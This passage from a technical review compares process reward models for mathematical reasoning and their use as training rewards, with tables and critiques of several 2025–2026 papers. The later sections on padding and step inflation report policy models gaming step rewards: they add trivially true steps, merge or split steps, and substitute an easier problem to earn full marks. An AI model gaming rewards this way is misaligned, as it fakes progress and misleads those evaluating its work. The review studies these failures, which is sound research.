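where $g$ combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, $h$ is the estimated value, and $\beta$ is a weight.

The formula comes from A*, the search algorithm that produced the logs in the maze experiments. A* adds the distance travelled to the estimated distance remaining, and the sum estimates the length of the whole route. Adding two probabilities doesn't estimate anything comparable, and the result can exceed 1. One could turn the probabilities into costs by taking negative logarithms, but

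$$-\log g - \log h = -\log(gh),$$

so the candidate with the lowest total cost would be the one with the highest product. Taken literally, the analogy is an argument for multiplying.

Chen and colleagues sampled 15 solutions to each of about 15,000 problems. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged every step, and the researchers trained the value head on soft Monte Carlo labels from eight completions per step. The judge's instructions blur the two criteria somewhat. Under them, the judge should mark a step correct only if it rests on accurate premises and contributes to solving the problem, and should mark valid but unhelpful steps "unnecessary". The correctness labels are binary, so unnecessary steps had to be labelled either correct or incorrect. If they were labelled incorrect, the correctness head already measures some usefulness.

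The table gives best-of-N accuracy averaged over three test sets (GSM8K, MATH-500 and Gaokao2023) and three numbers of candidates (128, 256 and 512). In each row, the policy model and all the reward models share one base model.

| Base model | Majority vote | Copied outcome labels | Correctness labels only | Monte Carlo labels only | BiRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 58.9% | 59.9% | 59.0% | **61.0%** |
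| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 64.7% | 66.3% | 66.3% | **68.3%** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 50.3% | 51.5% | 51.3% | **54.1%** |

Combining the scores improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points over the best single score. On MATH-500, BiRM's lead over the correctness-only model grew with more candidates. For the 7B model, going from 128 to 512 candidates lowered the correctness-only model's accuracy from 60.3% to 58.4% and raised BiRM's from 62.4% to 63.4%. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that one head overrates, but the other head is less likely to overrate the same solution.

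In beam search with 100 candidates, BiRM beat both the correctness-only model and the model trained on copied outcomes in all nine combinations of base model and test set. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from 0.1 to 3.8 points. The correctness-only model was the worse of the two on GSM8K but usually the better one elsewhere, so having both scores also means the user doesn't need to know in advance which one suits the problems. With only four candidates, BiRM's lead was mostly smaller, and on GSM8K with the 3B model it was slightly behind. Beam search itself added little accuracy. On MATH-500 with the 7B model, BiRM reached 62.5% by beam search over 100 candidates and 62.4% by picking from 128 finished solutions.

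Chen and colleagues also varied the value labels. On MATH-500 with the 7B model and 512 candidates, accuracy was 63.4% with soft Monte Carlo labels, 62.8% with hard ones and 61.1% with outcomes copied onto every step. Copying outcomes requires no completions, yet it still gave higher accuracy than the correctness-only model, which reached 58.4%.

Their analysis of PRMBench suggests why two scores might help. The correctness-only model was better at detecting errors in early steps, and the value-only model was better in later ones. This is probably because value is hard to predict when most of the solution is still unwritten, and becomes easier to predict as the answer becomes clear.

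The gains may be somewhat inflated, however, because BiRM has a setting, $\beta$, that the methods it is compared with lack. Chen and colleagues used a different $\beta$ for nearly every combination of base model and test set, ranging from 1.0 to 3.5. If they chose these weights using test results, part of the one-to-three-point advantage comes from the tuning. Since every weight is at least 1, the usefulness score always counts at least as much as the validity score.

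Another experiment raises doubt about the explanation by suggesting that some of BiRM's gain could come simply from averaging out the mistakes of two imperfect scorers. Chen and colleagues applied the same formula to an outcome reward model and a process reward model already published by the RLHFlow project. With 256 candidates, the combination reached 57.8%, compared with 56.6% for the process model and 51.4% for the outcome model. They take this as a sign that the method generalizes. But RLHFlow's process reward models learned from Monte Carlo labels, so both scores measure usefulness, and the combination gained 1.2 points over the process model without any validity score.

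### DuaShepherd multiplies them

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, started from two existing datasets. They trained one reward model on PRM800K, with neutral steps counted as correct, and another on Math-Shepherd's hard Monte Carlo labels. Both then scored every step of the Math-Shepherd solutions, which gave each step a soft label for correctness and one for "potential", meaning usefulness. Finally, a new model with two heads learned to predict both labels. Its overall score for a step is the product

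$$R = R_{\text{correctness}} \times R_{\text{potential}}.$$

This pipeline needs no new completions or human labels, but the resulting model inherits the mistakes of the first two. On 1,000 solutions, the correctness labels had an F1 of 79.6% (here, the harmonic mean of precision and recall) when compared with labels from the judge o1-mini.

The table shows the results on ProcessBench. All the models have 7 billion parameters.

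| Score | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate correctness model | 61.2 | 66.1 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| Separate potential model | 60.3 | 27.8 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 25.3 |
| Product of the separate models | 74.5 | 67.7 | 54.7 | **55.2** | 63.0 |
| Joint model, correctness head | 63.9 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Joint model, potential head | 65.0 | 29.5 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 27.2 |
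| Joint model, product | **78.7** | **68.3** | **60.2** | 54.9 | **65.5** |

Surprisingly, a model with an F1 of 25.3% can improve one with 57.5%, but about 60% of the improvement comes from GSM8K, where the two separate models are equally good. Validity and usefulness nearly coincide on grade-school problems, so the potential model provides a second estimate of nearly the same property. On MATH, where the two criteria differ more often, multiplying the separate scores adds only 1.6 points.

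For best-of-N selection, three policy models each wrote 64 solutions to the 500 problems of MATH500.

| Selector | Mistral-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate correctness model | 47.2% | 59.4% | 80.8% |
| Separate potential model | 47.2% | 54.4% | 82.0% |
| Product of the separate models | 49.8% | 60.2% | 82.4% |
| Joint model, correctness head | 50.6% | **62.6%** | 80.4% |
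| Joint model, potential head | 50.4% | 56.0% | 82.4% |
| Joint model, product | **52.6%** | 62.2% | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 36.2% | 55.6% | **84.0%** |
| At least one solution correct | 75.0% | 86.2% | 89.0% |

The product is clearly best only for Mistral, the weakest policy model. With DeepSeekMath, the correctness head alone selects correct solutions to two more of the 500 problems than the product does. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the large gap between the two heads, since multiplying by an unreliable score can spoil a good ranking. With Qwen, the product does no better than the potential head alone, and a majority vote beats every reward model by at least eight problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training solutions came from older models and look too different from Qwen's, which contain Chinese text and garbled characters. If so, training data more like Qwen's solutions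 might restore the advantage, but their experiments don't test this.

The solutions each scorer picked for Mistral suggest how the product helps. When the potential model picked a wrong solution, its correctness score was often near 0, and the wrong solutions picked by the correctness model often had potential scores near 0. Multiplying the scores rules out both kinds of choice. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81 across all the Mistral solutions but only 0.39 among the wrong ones, so they disagree most on wrong solutions, where a second score is most helpful.

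Joint training scored 2.8 points higher for Mistral and 2.5 points higher on ProcessBench than multiplying the separate models' scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that learning the two scores together improves both. But much of the gain may not depend on having two heads, because a model they trained with a single head to predict the product directly reached 51.4% and 64.4%, more than half of the gain in both cases. The remaining gain is six problems for Mistral and about one point of F1 on ProcessBench. The correctness head also learned from Math-Shepherd's solutions, whereas the separate correctness model was trained only on PRM800K's. Training a correctness-only model on the same new labels would show whether the second head or the new solutions helped.

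### Compensation or veto

The choice between adding and multiplying the scores matters most when they disagree. The next table shows possible first steps for simplifying 16/64. As before, each step's value is its success rate in eight tries. The validity scores are invented, but a good, imperfect model might give similar ones.

| First step | Validity score | Value | Sum, β = 1 | Sum, β = 3 | Product |
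|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Divide both numbers by 16 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 3.95 | 0.95 |
| B. "Both numbers are even" | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.71 | 3.21 | 0.72 |
| C. Cancel the sixes | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 3.30 | 0.30 |
| D. "16/64 = 1/3" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

All three formulas put A first and D last. With equal weights, the sum ranks B above C, but it ranks C above B at $\beta = 3$, the weight Chen and colleagues used for the 7B model on MATH-500. The sum lets usefulness make up for a lack of validity, and the weight determines by how much. Even with perfect validity scores, 1 for B and 0 for C, the sum would rank C above B at any weight above 4.

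A validity score close to 0 keeps the product close to 0, whatever the other score is. The product is therefore the safer choice if the reasoning has to be sound. If only the answer matters, the product rejects solutions like C unnecessarily.

A low value score can also veto a valid step, which is less desirable. On a very hard problem, a valid step might have a validity score of 0.95 and a value of 0.10, for a product of 0.095. An invalid shortcut with scores of 0.30 and 0.90 would rank higher, with a product of 0.27. Raising the validity score to a power before multiplying would change its relative weight, as $\beta$ does for the sum, but DuaShepherd weights both scores equally. Wu and colleagues suggest exploring adaptive weighting.

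Another option is to let only a wrong final answer cancel the reward. *StructReward* (2026), a reward for training models on problems with images, multiplies the score for the reasoning steps by the correctness of the final answer. Good steps can't compensate for a wrong answer, and the step score only separates solutions with correct answers. A solution with step C would keep its credit for the answer and could lose only the part of the reward that depends on its steps.

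### Is the product a probability?

Wu and colleagues justify the multiplication by the chain rule of probability. Let $C$ be the event that the steps so far are correct and $S$ the event that the final answer will be correct. The chain rule is

$$\Pr(C, S) = \Pr(C)\,\Pr(S \mid C).$$

The second factor is the chance of success given that the steps are correct. The potential head is not trained to estimate this. Its labels come from completions of every prefix, valid or not, so what it could learn at best is the overall chance of success,

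$$\Pr(S) = \Pr(C)\,\Pr(S \mid C) + \Pr(\text{not } C)\,\Pr(S \mid \text{not } C).$$

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step in the same way, as the probability of a correct answer given the problem and the prefix. The definition does not require the prefix to be correct.

Multiplying $\Pr(C)$ by $\Pr(S)$ gives the joint probability only if the two events are independent. They probably aren't, because valid reasoning should make a right answer more likely. Wu and colleagues call the two scores orthogonal, but they also report a correlation of 0.81, which doesn't suggest independence.

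The mistake can change a ranking. Take two invented prefixes whose validity the model is unsure about:

| | Prefix 1 | Prefix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the steps are valid | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Chance of success if they are valid | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Chance of success if they are not | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Overall chance of success | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.37 | **0.38** |
| Probability of valid steps and a right answer | **0.54** | 0.40 |

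The product is higher for prefix 2, although prefix 1 is more likely to be valid and lead to the right answer. For prefix 1, the product counts the doubt about validity twice, because that doubt has already lowered the overall chance of success. This problem disappears when the model is nearly certain about validity. The product correctly equals the value if the steps are certain to be valid, and 0 if they are certain to be invalid.

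The hard labels cause a further discrepancy, because a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels estimates the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds, not the value. For step D, that chance is 0.90, although the value is 0.25. Wu and colleagues converted the model's outputs into soft labels, but these still estimate the chance that at least one completion in eight succeeds.

A smaller problem is that the first factor, "the steps so far are correct", is about the whole prefix, but PRM800K's labels are for individual steps. The prefix labels of Jia and colleagues would fit the formula better.

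Training the second head only on prefixes that a judge has accepted would supply the missing conditional probability. ReasonEval already has the right structure, because its positive class means "valid and useful":

$$p_+ = \Pr(\text{valid}) \times \Pr(\text{useful} \mid \text{valid}).$$

With probabilities of 0.6 for positive and 0.3 for neutral, the two factors are 0.9 and 0.67, and their product is 0.6. DuaShepherd's product may still be a good ranking rule, but only experiments can justify it, as with BiRM's sum.

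### The effect of a fixed threshold

The results on ProcessBench also depend on the threshold. Wu and colleagues used 0.5 for every model, whereas the usual procedure is to choose each model's threshold using the GSM8K part of the benchmark, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does.

A fixed threshold sounds fair, but it isn't equally strict for single scores and products. A step that scores 0.7 on both heads passes each of them and fails the product, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. A product of two probabilities is never larger than either one, so the product flags every step that at least one head flags, and some that neither does. The potential score in effect sets the threshold for correctness:

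| Potential score | Correctness score needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Below 0.5 | No score is enough |

The product therefore can't accept more flawless solutions than the correctness head alone, so any rise in F1 must come from locating more errors.

Reward models trained on PRM800K have plenty of room for such a rise because they tend to be too lenient. *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested the Qwen team's version on Omni-MATH and found that it accepted 87.2% of flawless solutions but located only 27.1% of first errors, for an F1 of 41.3%. If a stricter threshold changed these figures to 75% and 40%, F1 would rise to 52.2%, although their average would hardly change. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two figures, so for a given average it is higher when they are closer together, whatever the reason they moved closer.

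Some of DuaShepherd's gain in error detection could therefore come from strictness alone. The OlympiadBench figures are consistent with this. The separate potential model has an F1 of 8.9% there, so it presumably flags very few real errors by itself, yet multiplying by its scores raises F1 from 51.6% to 54.7%. This could happen if multiplying lowers the scores slightly and pushes some of them below 0.5. It could also happen if the potential model ranks steps sensibly but scores them all too high, in which case it would be adding real information.

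One could distinguish between these explanations by choosing the best threshold for each score on a separate set of problems and then comparing the scores. The objection doesn't apply to the gains on MATH500, because best-of-N selection only ranks solutions and needs no threshold. Those gains are also smaller, with the product of the separate models' scores beating the better model by 0.4 to 2.6 points.

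### Putting the outcome into the step's target

Two other methods link the steps to the final answer during training and produce one score instead of two. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, conditional reward modelling, which applies the chain rule more carefully. CRM, one of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues compared with their Prefix Utility Model, uses this method.

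The model predicts $h(t)$, the probability that the solution enters a "wrong state" at step $t$, given that it hasn't done so before. In a wrong state, the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The probability of having avoided wrong states up to step $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big).$$

If $h$ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for three steps, $S$ falls from 0.90 to 0.72 and then to 0.29. Each factor $1 - h$ is conditional on the steps before it, so the product $S$ is a valid probability. The method assumes that a solution with no wrong state ends in the right answer, so $S$ at the last step, $T$, is the probability that the answer is right.

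Training uses three losses. For a solution with a right answer, the loss is $-\log S(T)$, which pushes all the $h(t)$ down. For a wrong answer, one loss is $-\log(1 - S(T))$, which requires a wrong state somewhere, and another is

$$-\log\Big[h(z)\prod_{k=1}^{z-1}\big(1-h(k)\big)\Big],$$

which requires it at the labelled step $z$. In the example, if the answer is wrong and the label says step 3, these two losses are 0.34 and 0.84.

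The last of these losses turned out to be essential. The table shows best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500, with solutions by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, when the researchers applied this loss to only part of the wrong solutions.

| Share of wrong solutions with a labelled step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 47.6% |
| 25% | 52.0% |
| 50% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 56.6% |

Without labelled steps, the model did worse than a majority vote (44.8%). The other two losses constrain only the product over all steps, so the model can satisfy them while marking the wrong step as faulty. A few labelled steps largely fix this problem.

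With all the labels, the method beat a standard process reward model trained on the same data (54.6%) and the closest competing method (55.8%). Its advantage was larger in beam search with 100 candidates, where it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on Gaokao2023 to 48.4%, compared with 43.8% for the next best method. With Llama-3.1-8B the results were more mixed, and a competing method did slightly better on MATH500.

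Zhang, Shan and colleagues also used $\log(1 - h(t))$ as the reward for each step in reinforcement learning. These rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, and none of them can be positive, so an extra step never raises the total. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.8% on MATH500 after training with this reward alone, compared with 71.6% after training with the standard process reward model and 76.2% after training with a reward based on checking the final answer.

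The score measures usefulness because it is trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which count a solution as wrong from the first step from which none of eight completions reached the right answer. Steps C and D both pass, and a perfect conditional reward model would accept the cancelled sixes. The paper describes $S(t)$ as the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, but defines it as the probability that the solution hasn't gone wrong yet. That probability is higher than the chance of success whenever the remaining steps could still go wrong.

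Hindsight relabelling keeps a validity score but merges it with the outcome. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, complete a solution several times from each step and compute

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma^{\,n-t} z$$

for each completion. Here $r_t$ is a score for the step itself, $z$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $n$ is the total number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of 0.9. The average over five completions becomes the training target. For mathematics, $r_t$ came from the Qwen team's released 7B model.

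This is BiRM's sum with a weight on the outcome that depends on the distance to the end. The weight is 0.9 one step before the end and 0.35 ten steps before it. The validity score therefore counts for more early in the solution and usefulness gains weight later, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding about where each score detects errors best. As a side effect of the discount, a prefix that leads to the right answer by a long route gets a lower target than one that gets there quickly.

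Merging the two scores also loses information that a model with two heads would keep. Step C, with a validity score of 0.30 and one step to go, would have a target of 0.30 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.20. A sound step with a validity score of 0.95 would have the same target if only 28% of completions from it succeeded.

In step-by-step generation on MATH problems, Shen and colleagues had the policy model propose several next steps and kept the best one. Choosing by the Qwen model's score gave an accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 68.5% without selection. Choosing by the relabelled value gave 79.9%. They trained only a small scoring layer on top of the frozen Qwen model, so the improvement required little training. But choosing by the relabelled value also took into account the policy model's own probability for each candidate, so the relabelling may not account for all of the extra 3.6 points.

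### Two scores from final answers alone

SPRM (Bao and colleagues, November 2026) also has two heads, but both are trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right. It therefore does not replicate BiRM or DuaShepherd, which train one of their scores on judgements of correctness.

To train the first head, the researchers fit a small network that takes vectors representing a solution's steps and predicts whether the solution succeeds. They then move all the vectors gradually from blank to their real values and credit each step with its share of the change in the prediction. They keep a step's label only if blanking out that step alone gives a similar result. The second head learns how a step performs across problems. Its label is positive if solutions containing similar steps succeed more often than average. The final score is the unweighted average of the two heads' scores.

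| Score | First errors located | Flawless solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit within the solution | 42.7% | 79.0% | 55.4% |
| Success of similar steps elsewhere | 26.0% | 46.9% | 33.4% |
| Average of the two | 51.2% | 73.3% | **60.0%** |

As with DuaShepherd, adding a weak score improves a much stronger one, and the combination locates more errors but accepts fewer flawless solutions. Bao and colleagues included a control that helps with the threshold question. When they trained the second head on randomly chosen steps instead of similar ones, the combined model was almost as strict, accepting 74.6% of flawless solutions, but its F1 was only 55.2%. For this model, at least, greater strictness brought no gain without additional information.

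The second head might even give step C a low score, although nobody has labelled any step for validity. Cancelling digits works for 16/64 but fails for 12/24 and most other fractions, so solutions that use the trick should usually end in wrong answers. A bad rule of inference fails in other cases, and comparing a step with similar steps in other problems is a rough way to check for that. Whether this works depends on which steps count as similar. If the vectors for "Cancel the sixes: 16/64 = 1/4" mostly reflect the numbers, the step's nearest neighbours will be correct simplifications of 16/64, and it will still get a good score.

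## Using step scores as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, step scores change the policy model itself. Most of the experiments in this section use GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ solutions to each problem, gives solution $i$ a reward $r_i$, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Researchers call $A_i$ the advantage, although it compares whole solutions and does not measure the change in value across a step. Training makes the tokens of a solution more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Researchers can combine the step scores into the single reward $r_i$, or give the tokens of each step a separate advantage.

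Faults in a reward model matter more in training than in selection. Suppose the reward model overrates an odd kind of solution that the policy model writes once in a thousand attempts. In best-of-8 selection, such a solution turns up for only 0.8% of problems, so the fault can spoil at most that share of the choices. Training, however, can make the odd solutions more common. In its textbook form, it maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model, and the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each solution $y$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. If the odd solutions score 0.5 higher than the rest and $\beta = 0.05$, their odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which takes their probability from 0.1% to 96%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and GRPO also rescales the rewards, but the probabilities shift in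 the same direction.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found a large gap of this kind. They trained a 1.5B policy model with a single reward, the product of the step scores from the Qwen team's released 7B model, which does well at both selection and error detection. The policy model then solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.1% after training on final answers. On a set of hard problems, the step scores rose quickly during training while the share of right answers stayed almost flat. The gap was much smaller for a 7B policy model, which solved 92.0% of GSM8K problems after training on step scores and 92.3% after training on final answers.

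### Padding and step inflation

A reward model that judges each step on its own might give scores of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90 to the ticket trace that begins with "3 × 8 = 26" and ends at £46. The policy model could then add six true remarks, such as "8 is greater than 5", that score 0.95 each. It could also write the whole solution as one step, which would score 0.10 because it contains the error.

| Reward for the solution | Three steps | With six padding steps | Merged into one step |
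|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.90 | 7.60 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The answer is still wrong, but padding has raised the average by a third and quadrupled the sum. In general, if $k$ of $n$ steps are valid, adding $m$ valid steps raises the valid share from $k/n$ to $(k+m)/(n+m)$, which approaches 1 as $m$ grows, however bad the original solution was. The product has the opposite weakness, since it slightly favours merging steps. Padding would not affect a reward for progress.

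GRPO can magnify the effect. If all four solutions in a group are wrong, and three have an average step score of 0.63 while the padded one has 0.84, the padded solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A single right answer among three wrong ones would get the same advantage under a final-answer reward, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of the difference. GRPO therefore reinforces padding most strongly on problems the model can't solve.

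Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw this happen. Their reward model writes a reason and a verdict for every step, then a verdict on the whole solution. They trained it on labels from a majority vote over 16 automated checks, without known answers. One of their rewards for the policy model was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the overall verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. As training went on, the policy model split simple operations into more and more steps. Its solution to one problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later, with basic additions spread over several lines.

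This blended reward performed worst of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. Using only the overall verdict gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three test sets. A "selective" rule did best, at 44.0%. It takes each solution's advantage from the overall verdict and applies it only to the valid steps if it is positive, or only to the invalid steps if it is negative. Two of the three test sets have just 30 problems each, so a three-point lead is weak evidence that the selective rule is better.

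The selective rule also led to step inflation unless the researchers penalized the number of steps. The reward model missed most errors in very long solutions, so the rule had little to select. Under another rule, which gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, the policy model learned to put everything in a single step. Each valid step in a ten-step solution earned only 0.1, while a solution written as one step could earn 1.

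Policy models could exploit even the overall verdict. Before the researchers restricted the format of solutions, the models learned to follow a failed attempt with a different problem that they could solve. The reward model judged the second problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the tests fell to nearly zero. After the format rules prevented this, training on the verdicts gave an average of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers.

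### Supported sentences that add nothing

A related problem appeared outside mathematics when Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small models to answer questions about a supplied passage. If the final answer was right, each sentence of the reasoning got +1 if a separate checking model judged that the passage supported it and −1 if not. If the final answer was wrong, every token of the reasoning got −1. The models learned to write sentences that were correct but uninformative.

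The researchers added an "information gain penalty" to discourage this. For each supported sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the sentence earns

$$\max(0,\ 1 - 0.2L)$$

instead of 1, where $L$ is the number of times the solution has so far returned to that earlier sentence. The first near-repeat earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing.

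This penalty measures repetition, which is only one kind of padding. In the 16/64 problem, "Both numbers are even" and "64 is larger than 16" are useless, but they differ enough that each would probably earn the full reward.

The ablation, which removed one component at a time, suggests the penalty made only a small difference. The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets for a 1.5B model. The answer score measures overlap with the reference answer.

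| Training | Answer score | Answers supported by the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 38.7% | 77.3% |
| Full method | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| Without the information gain penalty | 61.1% | 77.9% |
| Without the penalty for repeated phrases | 54.7% | 74.1% |
| Without resampling | 54.3% | 67.2% |

A plain penalty for repeating the same phrases had a far larger effect, so much of the padding was probably literal repetition. Resampling had the largest effect. It cuts a solution just before its first unsupported sentence, has the model continue from there, and puts both versions in the same group. The comparison is then mainly between what follows the cut in each version, which gives a step-level signal without adding up step scores.

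Nie and colleagues also tested whether unsupported reasoning matters when the answer is right. They had a language model write new questions based on the unsupported statements in such cases. The 1.5B model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of these questions and a 1.7B model to 48.8%. These are not typical failure rates, because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions for each case. The results still show that a false statement that does no harm on one question, like the cancelling of digits in 16/64, can cause errors on another.

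### Steps that must be valid and new

In logic puzzles, a solver can check for repetition by meaning instead of wording. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write each deduction both in English and as a formula for the Z3 solver. Their method, SPRING, rewards a deduction only if it is valid and new.

Every valid deduction follows from the clues, so a test for novelty has to leave the clues out. SPRING rejects a deduction if it already follows from the earlier accepted deductions and the general rules of the puzzle, or if it is equivalent to a single clue. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla live in houses 1 to 3, one to a house. The clues are that Anna lives in house 1 and that Ben doesn't live in house 2.

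| Deduction, in order | Valid? | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben lives in house 3. | Yes | Yes |
| Ben doesn't live in house 1. | Yes | No, it follows from the previous line |
| Carla lives in house 2. | Yes | Yes, it also needs the clue about Anna |

The definition has a loophole. A first step that joins the two clues with "and" is valid, follows from no earlier deduction, and isn't equivalent to either clue, so it counts as new although it deduces nothing. A model trained for long enough might learn to write such steps.

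For puzzles whose translated clues are consistent, the total reward is

$$0.15p + 0.10f + 0.60a + (0.5 + 0.5a)(0.40n + 0.30c - 0.15d).$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of the answer, $n$ rewards new deductions, $c$ rewards agreement between the deductions and the answer, and $d$ penalizes contradictions. The terms $p$ and $f$ reward output that a program can read and that has the right format. If every term lies between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1.55 with ideal steps and 0.85 with no credit for its steps. A wrong answer with ideal steps earns 0.60, so good deductions can't make up for a wrong answer.

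The table shows the percentage of ZebraLogic puzzles solved. The final-answer column gives the better of two versions with different prompts.

| Policy model | Final-answer reward | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | **54.0** |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | **73.7** |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | **55.7** |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | **77.9** |

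Without the novelty term, three of the four models did worse than with a final-answer reward. But on Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, the version without the novelty term still beat the final-answer reward for every model. The full method did best on both sets and on a third set, made up of law-school admission questions.

For the 4B model, removing both the contradiction penalty and the novelty term gave 66.1%, which is better than removing the novelty term alone. Ali and colleagues suggest that a penalty without a reward for useful deductions may have given the model too little guidance. Compared with the version without novelty, the full method shortened solved traces from 35 steps to 22 and failed ones from 49 to 9.

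Ali and colleagues' ablation can't establish their conclusion that rewarding new deductions adds something beyond checking validity. The novelty term is the only part of the reward that gives credit for a valid deduction, so removing it also removes the reward for validity. A version that rewards every valid deduction, new or not, would separate the two effects.

### Five kinds of step

SCOPE-RL doesn't need a formal solver, because a language model judges what each step contributes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, train the policy model in two stages and use these judgements only in the second. The judge puts each step of a solution into one of five categories:

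- *useful*, if it advances the solution
- *mechanical*, if it is a correct but routine calculation
- *redundant*, if it repeats something already established
- *reversion*, if it needlessly goes back on correct reasoning
- *error*, if it contains a mistake

A solution with a wrong final answer gets a reward of 0, whatever its steps. For a right answer with $N$ steps, the reward is

$$Q = S_u \cdot \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\ln(N+1)},$$

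where $S_u$ is the share of useful steps and $r_k$ the share in each of the other categories. The weights $\lambda_k$ are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversions and 0.40 for errors. The last factor favours short solutions.

Padding therefore lowers the reward both by reducing the share of useful steps and by making the solution longer. However, validity affects the reward surprisingly little. The table shows the reward for a ten-step solution with a correct answer.

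| Steps | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ten useful | 0.455 |
| Nine useful, one mechanical | 0.407 |
| Nine useful, one redundant | 0.401 |
| Nine useful, one error | 0.393 |

An error reduces the reward by 14%, and a routine calculation reduces it by 10%. Errors are weighted eight times as heavily, but most of the loss in both cases comes from having one fewer useful step. The solution that cancels the sixes would earn nothing if that was its only substantial step. In a longer solution, the same cancellation would lower the reward hardly more than an ordinary multiplication would.

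The first stage prepares the model for this by giving it more right answers to learn from. If fewer than half of the solutions to a problem are right, the model gets a version with sub-questions, and a program checks its answers. In the ticket problem, the sub-questions might be how much the adults pay and how much the children pay. A sub-answer earns credit only if it and all earlier ones are right, and the final answer counts only if every sub-answer is right. The sub-answers and the final answer each make up half of the reward. A model that gets the adults' total wrong earns nothing, even if its final answer of £44 is right.

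Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on two collections of problems. They gave the final-answer baseline the same total training budget as the two stages combined.

| Training data and method | Average accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math, final answers | 55.8% | 56.8% | 6,936 |
| DAPO-Math, first stage only | 65.9% | 60.7% | 6,948 |
| DAPO-Math, both stages | 66.4% | 64.5% | 5,815 |
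| Big-Math, final answers | 53.6% | 59.7% | 8,228 |
| Big-Math, first stage only | 62.4% | 61.9% | 6,245 |
| Big-Math, both stages | 64.8% | 66.5% | 5,994 |

Nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from the sub-questions. The step categories add 0.5 and 2.4 points, but they more clearly shorten solutions and increase the share of useful steps. A different language model judged the steps for this evaluation, so the improvement isn't just overfitting to the judge used in training.

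Liu and colleagues' ablations show how easily a process reward can make a model less accurate. The model reached 65.9% in the first stage, and second-stage training with each altered reward lowered its accuracy. It fell to 58.8% without the share of useful steps, 60.9% without the penalties and 63.3% without the length factor. Replacing the step categories with one overall score from the judge gave 64.0%.

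### Giving the final answer priority

A final-answer check is reliable, but it gives GRPO no training signal when every answer in a group gets the same score. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group of eight will be wrong 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that this happened for 45.6% of MATH problems with their 1.5B model before training, and for 39.9% after one pass through the data.

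Recent designs differ in how they use step scores for such groups and for other groups. The table shows what the policy model learns from in each case.

| Design | Right and wrong answers | All answers wrong | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | Final answers | Step scores | Nothing |
| PROGRS | Final answers and step scores | Step scores | Step scores |
| SCOPE-RL, second stage | Final answers, and step scores for right ones | Nothing | Step scores |

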